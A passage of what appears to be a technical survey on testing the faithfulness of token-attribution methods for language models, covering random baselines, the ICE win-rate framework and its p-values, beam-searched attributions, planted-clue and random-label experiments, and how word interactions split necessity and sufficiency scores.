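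Random is still not an easy baseline to beat, and on some datasets it has a higher π-Soft-NC than several real methods. Most of the advantages over Random also appear only when π is above about 0.5, which in the sufficiency test means that most of the text is kept. On a 160-word review with π at 0.75, for example, the test removes about 40 words, and a good result shows that the method can identify words the model doesn't need. People usually use an attribution to find the few words that mattered most, and a lead that appears only at high π is weak evidence that a method can do that.

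The revision adds ReAGent to the methods it compares and introduces a second way of running the tests. In the dynamic protocol, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text after an experimenter erases a token, as it normally would. In the fixed protocol, the experimenter saves the attention weights from the original text and reuses them for every altered version.

Suppose a position gives three tokens attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the experimenter erases the first. Under the dynamic protocol, the model can shift its attention to the remaining two, for example by giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The second token may then make up for the loss of the first. Under the fixed protocol, their weights stay at 0.3 and 0.1, so nothing replaces the erased token's contribution.

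The dynamic protocol measures how the model responds to the altered text, including any change in its attention. The fixed protocol keeps the attention from the original text and measures whether the content of the chosen tokens mattered. This reduces the effect of strange attention patterns that appear only because part of the text is missing. But a model with fixed attention differs somewhat from the one people use, and the fixed protocol can't measure how well other words would have compensated for the erased ones.

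Fixing the attention weights may also favour some attribution methods. Value Zeroing keeps the weights fixed within a layer when it computes its scores, and Grad-ELLM uses the weights from the original text. Both are closer to the fixed test than occlusion, which removes a token and lets the model recompute everything. A method whose score improves under the fixed protocol may therefore have found the important content, or may only share the test's assumption about attention.

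## Comparing each explanation with random tokens under two kinds of perturbation

Diagnosticity compares each real attribution with a single random one. Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), a testing framework that Basu and Chakraborty introduced in 2026, makes 50 random comparisons for every text and repeats them with two ways of removing tokens. ICE uses hard erasure, takes the top 20% of tokens as the rationale, and compares them with random sets of the same size.

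Comparing explanations with random tokens changes many of the verdicts. Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with the older ERASER necessity score in 120 configurations, each a combination of one model, one dataset and one attribution method. The two disagreed in 44% of them, and in 92% of the disagreements only the ERASER score was positive. These ERASER scores were high, typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but random tokens scored about as high.

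### Fifty random sets for each text

The sufficiency version of the test has four steps:

1. Take the top-scoring 20% of tokens as the rationale.
2. Run the model on the rationale alone and compute the share of the prediction that it retains.
3. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and do the same for each.
4. Count how many of the random sets retain less than the rationale does.

The retained share is the normalised sufficiency score again, with an empty text as the baseline:

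retained share = (p(kept) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.78 on the full text, 0.72 on the rationale alone and 0.50 on an empty text. The rationale then retains (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the prediction. If the rationale scores higher than 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92%. The win rate for a dataset is the average over its texts, and a useless method should score about 50%.

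The effect size measures how far the rationale's score is from the random sets' average, in standard deviations of the random results. If the random sets in the example retain 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect size is (0.79 − 0.55) / 0.15 = 1.6. Basu and Chakraborty call anything above 0.8 large. A negative value means the rationale scored worse than the random average.

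On very short texts, 50 draws can't produce 50 different sets. A five-token text has a one-token rationale and only five possible sets, so about ten of the draws will match the rationale. If ties don't count as wins, even the best possible rationale will have a win rate of about 80%.

The formula also fails when the empty text gives the predicted class a higher probability than the full text does. The denominator is then negative, so a set that preserves more of the probability gets a lower score. Experimenters have to exclude such texts or compare the probabilities directly.

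### The smallest possible p-value

The p-value for a single text is the probability that a rationale no better than random would do at least this well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain how to calculate it from a limited number of random draws. If b of the m random sets do at least as well as the rationale, then:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1s count the rationale as one of the sets, so 50 draws give 51 sets. If the rationale is no better than random, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, and it comes first with probability 1/51. So the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02, however good the rationale is.

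In the example, four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the rationale, so p = 5/51 = 0.098. A 92% win rate on one text is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level, which would require the rationale to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets. An average win rate of 92% over hundreds of texts would be very strong evidence, so it matters which one a paper reports.

Researchers often use b/m instead, which gives a p-value of zero when the rationale beats every random set. Phipson and Smyth show that this is especially dangerous with many tests. Among 500 texts with useless rationales, about ten would get a zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

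Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to limit false positives to 10% of the results called significant. With 500 texts, the correction accepts k results only if the largest of their p-values is at most 0.10 × k/500. With 50 random draws, no p-value can be below 1/51, so either no texts pass or at least 99 do. But for LIME on a BERT sentiment classifier, they report significant results on 57 of the 500 texts (11.4%). That rate must be uncorrected, or come from more than 50 draws or from a method that can make p-values too small.

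### Do the results apply to soft scores?

The random sets in ICE always contain as many tokens as the rationale, so a method can't score better by keeping more of the text. Huang and Chan had to adjust the attribution scores to get a similar guarantee for soft erasure, but their adjustment equalises only the average amount kept.

A closer soft equivalent of ICE would shuffle a method's own scores among the tokens 50 times and run the soft test on each shuffle. The shuffled scores would have the same average and concentration as the real ones, and would differ only in which token gets which score. This would remove the mismatch that may explain ReAGent's very large ratios.

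The win rates don't carry over to soft scores, which also depend on the size of every token's attribution score. A method could find the right words and win often under ICE but have a poor Soft-NS because its attribution scores are too evenly spread.

### Deletion and replacement

One of ICE's two perturbations deletes the unwanted tokens and joins the remaining text. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples in the same dataset, which preserves the text's length but can still produce a jumble.

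Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) argue in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that removing tokens is a particular problem for text generators, because training them to predict the next token doesn't expose them to such damaged text. They generate fluent alternative texts instead. ICE's replacement only partly solves this problem, since it doesn't ensure that the borrowed tokens make sense together.

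Natural replacement words can also lower a model's accuracy more than artificial ones. When Hase and colleagues averaged a model's predictions over plausible replacements, its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best removal method. Unlike a blank, the replacements may carry evidence for a different answer.

To reduce this problem, Basu and Chakraborty blocked replacement tokens that would reveal a label. They blocked 49 tokens for SST-2 and 13 for e-SNLI, but none for AG News, where 18 topic words could still appear. They estimated that fewer than 0.2% of texts would receive a revealing token, assuming four random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000. A looser check of 490 complete texts found one in 3.7%. The 0.2% estimate seems too low for the sufficiency test, which replaces 80% of the text and so usually draws far more than four tokens. Win rates on affected and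 unaffected texts differed by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Neither perturbation is the same as zeroing parts of the embeddings. The closest evidence is a small experiment with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences:

| Perturbation | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

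Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes generators produce degenerate output. Win rates this far below 50% could mean that many random sets tied with the rationale, as they would if the model gave nearly the same output for any heavily masked text. The rates are therefore poor evidence that the attributions were wrong, but they are a reason to check how a generator responds to zeroed embeddings before trusting a soft score.

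### How much do the results change?

The seven models are GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LFM2 (2.6 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English tasks are short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). Basu and Chakraborty also tested the models in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. They computed attributions with gradients and with attention averaged over all layers and heads.

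The table gives the attention win rates in percent, first for deletion and then for replacement.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
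| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |

The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Its attention rationales beat 86.4% of random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, so a researcher who used only one perturbation would have called them either highly faithful or worse than random, depending on which one. Qwen's win rate on the same task stays near 77% under both perturbations. Basu and Chakraborty treat this agreement as a sign of genuine faithfulness. It is better evidence than a high win rate under one perturbation, although both tests could share a flaw.

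Most of the other changes are much smaller. The median difference between the two perturbations is about 3 points, and only four of the 28 differences exceed 10 points. Without Llama 3.2, the average on e-SNLI falls only from 71.3% to 69.7%.

Basu and Chakraborty report that changing the perturbation moves 5 of the 28 results across the threshold for positive evidence. Only three results in the table cross 50%, and one of those moves only from 50.3% to 49.4%. A threshold of 55% would give the reported five.

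They also say deletion gives higher win rates on most short-text configurations, by 8 to 44 points. It gives higher rates in 14 of the 21 short-text comparisons, but by at least 8 points in only six. On the long IMDb reviews, replacement gives higher win rates for four of the seven models, including Llama 3.2 (by 20.5 points) and Llama 3.1 (by 22.8). One possible reason is that a random fifth of a long review still contains several opinion words. Those words may be enough to preserve the prediction when the rest are deleted, but may not be when words from other reviews surround them.

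Win rates also changed substantially in other languages. DeepSeek's attention win rate in German fell from 43.2% with deletion to 12.0% with replacement, while Llama 3.1's in Arabic fell from 63.4% to 44.8%. Some configurations produced no valid output, including DeepSeek in Hindi and Chinese with replacement. Tokenization again makes the languages harder to compare, since GPT-2 uses about eight times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English.

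The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the perturbation. Across five prompts for SST-2, GPT-2's attention win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. This 29-point range is wider than all but one of the differences between perturbations in the table.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations. This makes a ranking fair for one perturbation, but the ranking may change under another. Comparing models is harder still because, as *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns, each model responds differently to masked text. Qwen's higher win rates are therefore weak evidence that its attributions are more faithful than Mistral's.

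### Are a third of the results worse than random?

Basu and Chakraborty call a configuration "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. With deletion, this applies to 18 of the 56 English configurations (seven models, four tasks and two attribution methods). But many methods that are no better than random would fall slightly below 50%, by chance or because of ties. The paper's figure has a line at 40%, and only two of the 18 are below it.

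A table of 95% confidence intervals in the paper covers five configurations, none of them among the 18. The most useful interval for comparison is for GPT-2 gradients in German, which had a win rate of 34.2% and an interval from 28.7% to 39.7%. If the English results have a similar margin of about 5.5 points, ten of the 18 compare with chance as follows:

| Configuration | Win rate | Distinguishable from 50%? |
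|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gradient, e-SNLI | 29.5% | Yes |
| DeepSeek, gradient, AG News | 39.1% | Yes |
| DeepSeek, gradient, SST-2 | 40.5% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, gradient, AG News | 42.2% | Yes |
| Llama 3.2, gradient, SST-2 | 42.4% | Yes |
| GPT-2, attention, IMDb | 44.0% | Borderline |
| LFM2, attention, SST-2 | 45.4% | No |
| Llama 3.1, gradient, SST-2 | 46.0% | No |
| Llama 3.1, attention, AG News | 47.5% | No |
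| DeepSeek, attention, AG News | 49.4% | No |

The other eight are gradient results between 40% and 50%. The margin for distinguishing them from chance is only approximate. The German interval is wider than a sample of 500 texts could produce, so results based on 500 texts would have a smaller margin, and those from 44% to 46% might then also count as below chance. But if all 56 methods were useless, one or two would probably fall below the margin by luck, so the results near 42% are less certain.

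The 18 consist of 14 of the 28 gradient configurations but only four of the 28 attention configurations. This difference is more informative than the overall proportion of about a third.

Some individual failures are easy to recognise. On a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient rationale for Llama 3.1 included "a" but none of these adjectives, and it scored worse than every random set. Basu and Chakraborty show several such cases, but they chose these cases as examples of failure, and Llama 3.1's average on SST-2 is close to chance.

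The lowest results also vary widely between prompts. GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt, 24.0% with another and 68.6% with a third. The model's accuracy with these prompts was between 31% and 34%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Gradients could in principle explain a guess faithfully, but this is a poor case for judging whether they find the words a model uses to solve a task.

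The lowest attention win rate with deletion in any language is GPT-2's 15.8% in French, with an interval from 11.2% to 20.4%, which taken alone would look like clear evidence that the attributions are worse than random. But in a separate test of rationale length, the same model, language and method had win rates between 47.6% and 49.0% at all five lengths, including 49.0% at the usual 20%. The win rate for GPT-2's gradients in German was also higher in that test, at 46.2% compared with 34.2%. The confidence intervals account for the choice of texts but not for whatever changed between the experiments, so the French result shouldn't count as established until someone explains the difference.

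### Agreement with human rationales

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether rationales that overlapped more with the words humans had marked were more faithful. They tested GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral with both attribution methods. All six correlations were between −0.018 and 0.033, and none was statistically significant.

With 351 to 493 texts per result, the data rule out correlations much above 0.13, so agreement with human highlights barely predicted which rationales would do well under ICE. This supports keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate, but noise in the win rates would also push the correlations towards zero. The GPT-2 results are weak evidence because the model was guessing on e-SNLI, so there is no reason to expect it to rely on the words people use to find the answer.

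### Integrated Gradients on the large models

Basu and Chakraborty left out Integrated Gradients (IG) on four of the seven models, those with 7 billion or more parameters, because it needed too much memory. IG was one of the stronger older methods in the comparison on GPT and OPT models, so its absence limits what we can conclude from ICE's results about gradient-based methods in general.

They say that IG does well on encoder models, but their BERT results are less favourable. The table shows each method's average sufficiency score and the share of texts on which it was significantly better than random.

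| Method | SST-2: sufficiency | SST-2: significant | IMDb: sufficiency | IMDb: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 11.4% | 0.182 | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.492 | 0% | 0.149 | 0% |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0% | 0.385 | 33.2% |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0% | 0.519 | 57.4% |

The ranking of the four methods almost reverses between the short film reviews in SST-2 and the long ones in IMDb, although both tasks require the same judgement. IG ranks second on SST-2 and last on IMDb, and it has no significant results on any of the five datasets in the BERT experiments. A recommendation based on SST-2 alone would favour LIME, which was not significantly better than random on any IMDb review.

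## Tests with a known answer, and attributions built to maximise the score

Random tokens show how low a faithfulness score can be. To find out how high it can be, Zhou and Shah searched directly for the attribution with the best necessity and sufficiency scores. If these scores measure faithfulness, that attribution should be an excellent explanation, and there would be little reason to use LIME or Integrated Gradients (IG) instead. A poor explanation would mean that the scores don't measure faithfulness well.

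### Searching for the best ranking

A hard erasure score depends only on the model, the text and the attribution's ranking of the tokens. Anyone who can run the model can therefore try different rankings and keep the one that scores highest.

To score necessity, Zhou and Shah delete the words one at a time, most important first, and average the drop in the output over every step from the full text to an empty one. To score sufficiency, they add the words to an empty text in the same order and average the remaining gap to the full output, so a lower score is better. The search maximises the necessity score minus the sufficiency score.

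In the earlier "really good" example, the output was 0 for an empty text, 0 for "really", 4 for "good" and 7 for both words. Ranking "good" first gives drops of 0, 7 and 7 and gaps of 7, 3 and 0, so the difference between the averages is 4.67 − 3.33 = 1.33. Ranking "really" first gives −1.33. Here there are only two rankings to compare, but a 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷, so Zhou and Shah use a beam search:

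1. Try every word in first place and compute the part of the score that depends on that choice.
2. Keep the B best candidates.
3. Extend each one with every remaining word and again keep the B best.
4. Repeat until every word has a place.

This works because the score is a sum over rationale lengths, so an unfinished ranking already has a partial score. The search produces only a ranking, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that it doesn't show how much more one word matters than another.

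They compared it with existing methods on a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences, using B = 100.

| Attribution | Necessity (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
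| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search does best on both scores at once. With B = 1, it reached a difference of 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per text, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

### A definition or a poor test?

Zhou and Shah conclude that people who accept these scores as the measure of quality should use the attribution that maximises them. Conversely, they point out, any attribution method can serve as a test if we score other methods by their distance from its output. Choosing a test therefore amounts to choosing a definition of importance, and that choice needs its own justification.

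The opposing view is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people optimise it. The search tries many sentence fragments, and it could rank a word highly just because deleting it from one unusual fragment disrupts the model's output. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this.

They first tried other scores. The search changed the predicted class by removing the fewest words (25.2% of the text, against 28.1% for LIME). It was slightly worse than LIME and occlusion at finding the one word whose removal changes the class. Occlusion is by definition the best possible method on that test, and on one that correlates each word's attribution with the effect of deleting it.

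Random attributions scored highest on a fourth test, which adds words from least to most important and measures whether the output rises steadily. A good attribution gives the lowest ranks to words that count against the prediction, so the output falls before it rises, which lowers the attribution's score.

They then added random noise to the rankings. If the search's high scores had depended on quirks of an exact order, small changes to that order should have lowered them sharply. The scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some tests, but they stayed the best even after heavy reshuffling.

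All these checks still delete words and watch the same model, so they could share a flaw. Zhou and Shah therefore also trained models on data with planted clues, a method from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They gave each review a random label, which made its original words useless, and then made one of three changes that revealed the label:

- They added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent".
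- They added a sentence such as "This is a great movie!"
- They swapped common words, for example using "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

Texts were altered either for both labels or for only one. If a text has n planted words, precision is the share of the attribution's top n words that were planted.

| Attribution | Word, both labels | Word, one label | Sentence, both | Sentence, one | Swaps, both | Swaps, one | Average |
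|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
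| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Beam search and LIME had the same average precision, although beam search was clearly ahead on the scores it optimised. Gradient found slightly more planted words than IG, although its score was less than half of IG's. The comparison is loose because the two tables use different models, but it suggests that the scores can separate good methods from random ones and are much less reliable for ranking the good ones.

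The search leads most clearly when the planted sentence appears with only one label. Deleting that sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other class, which is the kind of change the necessity score measures. When both labels have planted sentences, deleting one doesn't create an example of the other class, and the advantage disappears.

The planted words are also an imperfect answer key. A single swapped word can reveal the label, so a model can predict the label without using every planted word, and a faithful attribution might leave some out. This probably explains part of the low precision in the columns for swaps.

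One advantage of a planted answer over an erasure score is that the attribution method can't access it and so can't optimise for it. The same is true of the LongRA cue check and HETA's test with a relevant half of a paragraph, but both assume that the model uses the relevant words. Random labels make that assumption much safer because the planted words are the only reliable clue.

### Can a search maximise the soft scores?

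Beam search doesn't carry over to Soft-NS and Soft-NC, because these depend on the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. Zhou and Shah suggested gradient descent for such measures but didn't try it.

Maximising the original soft scores takes no search, because giving every token an attribution of 1 earns the maximum on both tests. For these scores, the argument that optimisation exposes a poor test is correct. By contrast, the best ranking under the hard scores finds most of the planted words.

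Fixing the retained fraction π rules out this trick. An optimiser would then have to divide a fixed amount of text among the tokens, and the resulting attribution could be informative. It is not known whether it would find planted words better than LIME does, and this can't be inferred from Zhou and Shah's results for the hard scores.

### A task with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) used random labels and planted no clues, so no word or position was related to the label and a model had nothing to learn. They built three datasets of 20-token texts. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, one mixed full stops and commas, and one put a set of different punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

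Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded the top token from each of six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and gradients and IG, each with and without multiplication by the input.

If a method has no bias, its top token should fall equally often on every position and every kind of word. They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, in three ways:

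- Aggregate bias is the distance between a method's choices over all ten runs and an even spread.
- Attribution bias is the method's average distance from the other five methods on the same model.
- Consistency is the average distance between runs with different seeds.

The table gives the aggregate bias for BERT on the punctuation data, together with the necessity and sufficiency scores. Both scores are unnormalised changes in probability, so a faithful method should have high necessity and low sufficiency.

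| Attribution | Position bias | Word bias | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| IG × input | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient was the most biased method here, with the highest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. ModernBERT, the newer model, usually had less position bias than BERT but more word bias.

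Neither score reflects these differences. Someone who looked only at Gradient's sufficiency of 0.00 would think its top token preserved the prediction perfectly. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the scores can't detect biased attributions when the model has failed to learn its task. They suggest treating values near zero as a warning about the model.

This failure is fairly narrow, because if no token has much effect on the prediction, every method should get a necessity of zero. The normalised scores could behave worse, because their denominator may be tiny for such a model. Kamp and colleagues didn't test the normalised or soft versions.

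The averages may also be near zero because the scores, as the paper describes them, are changes in the probability of the correct label, which is random here. If deleting a token raises the probability of one class by 0.2, it raises the correct label's probability on about half of the texts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest, so the average is close to zero however large the individual changes are. ModernBERT's sufficiency of −0.07 for SHAP is far from zero for an average calculated this way, so the code may have tracked a different class. Measuring the probability of the class that the model predicted would have avoided this uncertainty.

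Kamp and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect statements about causes, and these did learn their task, with F1 above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and was presented in all six possible orders. If one sentence dominates the prediction wherever it stands, the token with the highest attribution should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentences. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last. The attribution methods could be biased, but a faithful method would show the same pattern if the classifier relied more on later sentences. The paper doesn't report necessity or sufficiency for this task, where the scores would have been more informative.

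### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion is in effect a necessity test on a single token. LIME, KernelSHAP and ReAGent also work by altering the text and measuring the output, so all four may score well partly because they resemble the tests. Sarpong and Commey describe a more extreme case, a test of whether attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. IG passes automatically because its formula guarantees that sum.

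The results so far don't show a consistent advantage for perturbation methods. LIME and SHAP were the best existing methods in Zhou and Shah's comparison, but occlusion did slightly worse than IG. On GPT and OPT models, IG had a higher average Soft-NS than LIME on all three tasks. This may be partly because IG and the soft scores both use a zero baseline.

A different definition of faithfulness can favour gradients just as strongly. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) studies differentiable classifiers over continuous data. It requires the sign of a feature's score to match the direction of the feature's influence, and proves that gradients offer the strongest possible guarantee of this kind.

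The usual defence of erasure tests is that faithfulness means responding to interventions. If the word "good" mattered, the output would have been different without it, so a method that measures this effect is measuring the right thing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed.

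They turn this into a condition called agreement. An attribution must predict the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The result depends on which interventions we include. If the predicted effect of removing several words is the sum of their attributions, the "really good" example gives:

| | Remove "really" | Remove "good" | Remove both |
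|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in output | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Input×Gradient | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Occlusion gives the exact effect of removing either word alone, because it measures that effect directly, but it gives the wrong effect for removing both. IG and the Shapley value are right only when both words are removed. A test that removes one word at a time therefore favours occlusion by construction, while a test that removes larger groups can show whether occlusion's measurements generalise. Agreement also uses the attributions in their original units, so it doesn't need to convert them to the 0 to 1 range as soft erasure does.

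Interactions between words can distort the results of even a test that removes groups of words step by step. If either "great" or "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, removing just one of them has no effect. As *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out, the test then counts whichever word is removed first as useless.

### Should the model have trained on erased text?

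A method and a test can also share an error. Suppose a classifier treats blanks as a sign of a negative review. Blanking any word in a positive review then lowers the positive score, so occlusion rates even irrelevant words as important, and a test that uses the same blanks supports those ratings. *AttributionLab* (2023) found evidence of this kind of problem with image models whose important pixels were known by design. The rankings from perturbation tests agreed much less with the known answer when the altered images were unlike anything the model had seen.

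Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, dealt with this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and the other half had a random share of their tokens, from 0% to 100%, replaced by the mask token. This didn't reduce performance on intact text across 16 datasets. Models without this training did worse on fully masked text than always guessing the most common class would, which is a reason to be careful with any blank baseline.

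They then masked the top-ranked tokens step by step, recomputing the attributions after each step. The table shows how much more performance fell than with random masking, averaged over all amounts of masking. Unlike "absolute" attributions, "signed" ones distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it. The bAbI-2 dataset contains questions about simple invented stories.

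| Attribution | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input×Gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Input×Gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar say masking methods can be expected to win because the model has been trained to handle masks. That training removes the objection about strange inputs, but occlusion and the test still use the same mask token. The paper doesn't compare against ordinary fine-tuning, where they consider the test invalid, so it can't show how much the training helped occlusion. On SST-2, taking absolute values also lowers occlusion's score by 35 points, more than the 20-point gap between signed occlusion and signed IG.

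For Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, an intervention meets the second condition for faithfulness, validity, only if the model was trained on the altered inputs or explicitly regularised for them. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so the mask token represents missing information. They compute IG for this model with the mask embedding as the baseline instead of zeros.

Even this doesn't fully meet their condition. They write that the IG path runs through states the model was trained on, but the path consists of blends of the mask and the real token, and the model only received one or the other during training. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the concepts built into the model, and none compares the predicted and actual effects of masking input tokens. The case for the new baseline is therefore theoretical so far.

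The soft scores in the earlier comparisons don't meet the condition either. BERT's training includes dropout on about 10% of the values in its embedding layer, but soft erasure can zero any share of them. A soft score that fails the condition may still be meaningful, but Hase and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar inputs remains unanswered. Fine-tuning on softly erased text could help, but only if people then used the fine-tuned model, because its scores might not apply to the original.

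## How to read mixed and negative results

A method can score well on necessity and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse, even when its attribution is right. This happens because some predictions require several words together, while others require only one of several.

### Two words, OR and AND

An example is a classifier that relies on only two of the words in a text. In the OR version, it gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the words is present and 0.5 if neither is. In the AND version, the probability is 0.9 if both words are present and 0.5 otherwise. Both versions give 0.9 for the full text and 0.5 for the zero baseline.

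| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency when only one of the words stays | 1 | 0 |
| Necessity when only that word goes | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion score of each word | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two words play identical roles, so a correct attribution must score them equally. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the words. It gives each word 0.2 in both models, because the output rises by 0.4 when the first word is added under OR and when the second is added under AND. The same attribution gets opposite results on the necessity and sufficiency tests, depending only on how the model combines the words.

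Without the clipping, the gap between the two normalised scores has a simple formula:

NS − NC = [p(kept) + p(removed) − p(full) − p(zero)] / [p(full) − p(zero)]

The gap is zero when the rationale and the rest of the text have separate effects that add up, as in the first worked example, where both scores were 0.75. It is positive when the rest of the text can replace the rationale, and negative when each depends on the other for its effect. The gap describes an interaction inside the model and is weak evidence of the attribution's quality.

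Soft scores reduce the contrast but don't remove it. Suppose each of the two words has an attribution score of 0.8, and the experimenter masks whole tokens independently, as Huang and Chan do. The sufficiency test keeps each word with probability 0.8. The average sufficiency for OR is the probability that at least one word survives, 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. For AND, it is the probability that both survive, 0.8² = 0.64. The necessity test removes each word with probability 0.8, so the necessity scores are 0.64 for OR and 0.96 for AND.

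| Scores of the two words | OR: sufficiency | OR: necessity | AND: sufficiency | AND: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 give the same averages as the middle row. The attribution in the last row keeps the same expected amount of text but puts all the weight on one word. Under AND, it scores higher than random on necessity (1 against 0.75) and lower on sufficiency (0 against 0.25). The classifier attributions on AG News showed this pattern, and those on MultiRC showed a weaker form of the opposite pattern, which OR would produce. Nobody has tested whether those classifiers combine words in these ways, but the explanation works even when every method keeps the same amount of text.

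Sometimes no ranking of the words can get the best score for both necessity and sufficiency. Edin and colleagues built a toy model that outputs 0.7 if either of two words is present, plus 0.3 if either of two other words is. Necessity is highest, at 0.60, when both 0.7 words are ranked first, because the output doesn't fall by 0.7 until both are gone. Sufficiency is best when one word from each pair is ranked first, because those two words preserve the whole output. In the AND version, where both words in a pair must be present, the two best orders swap.

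### Mixed results in real classifiers

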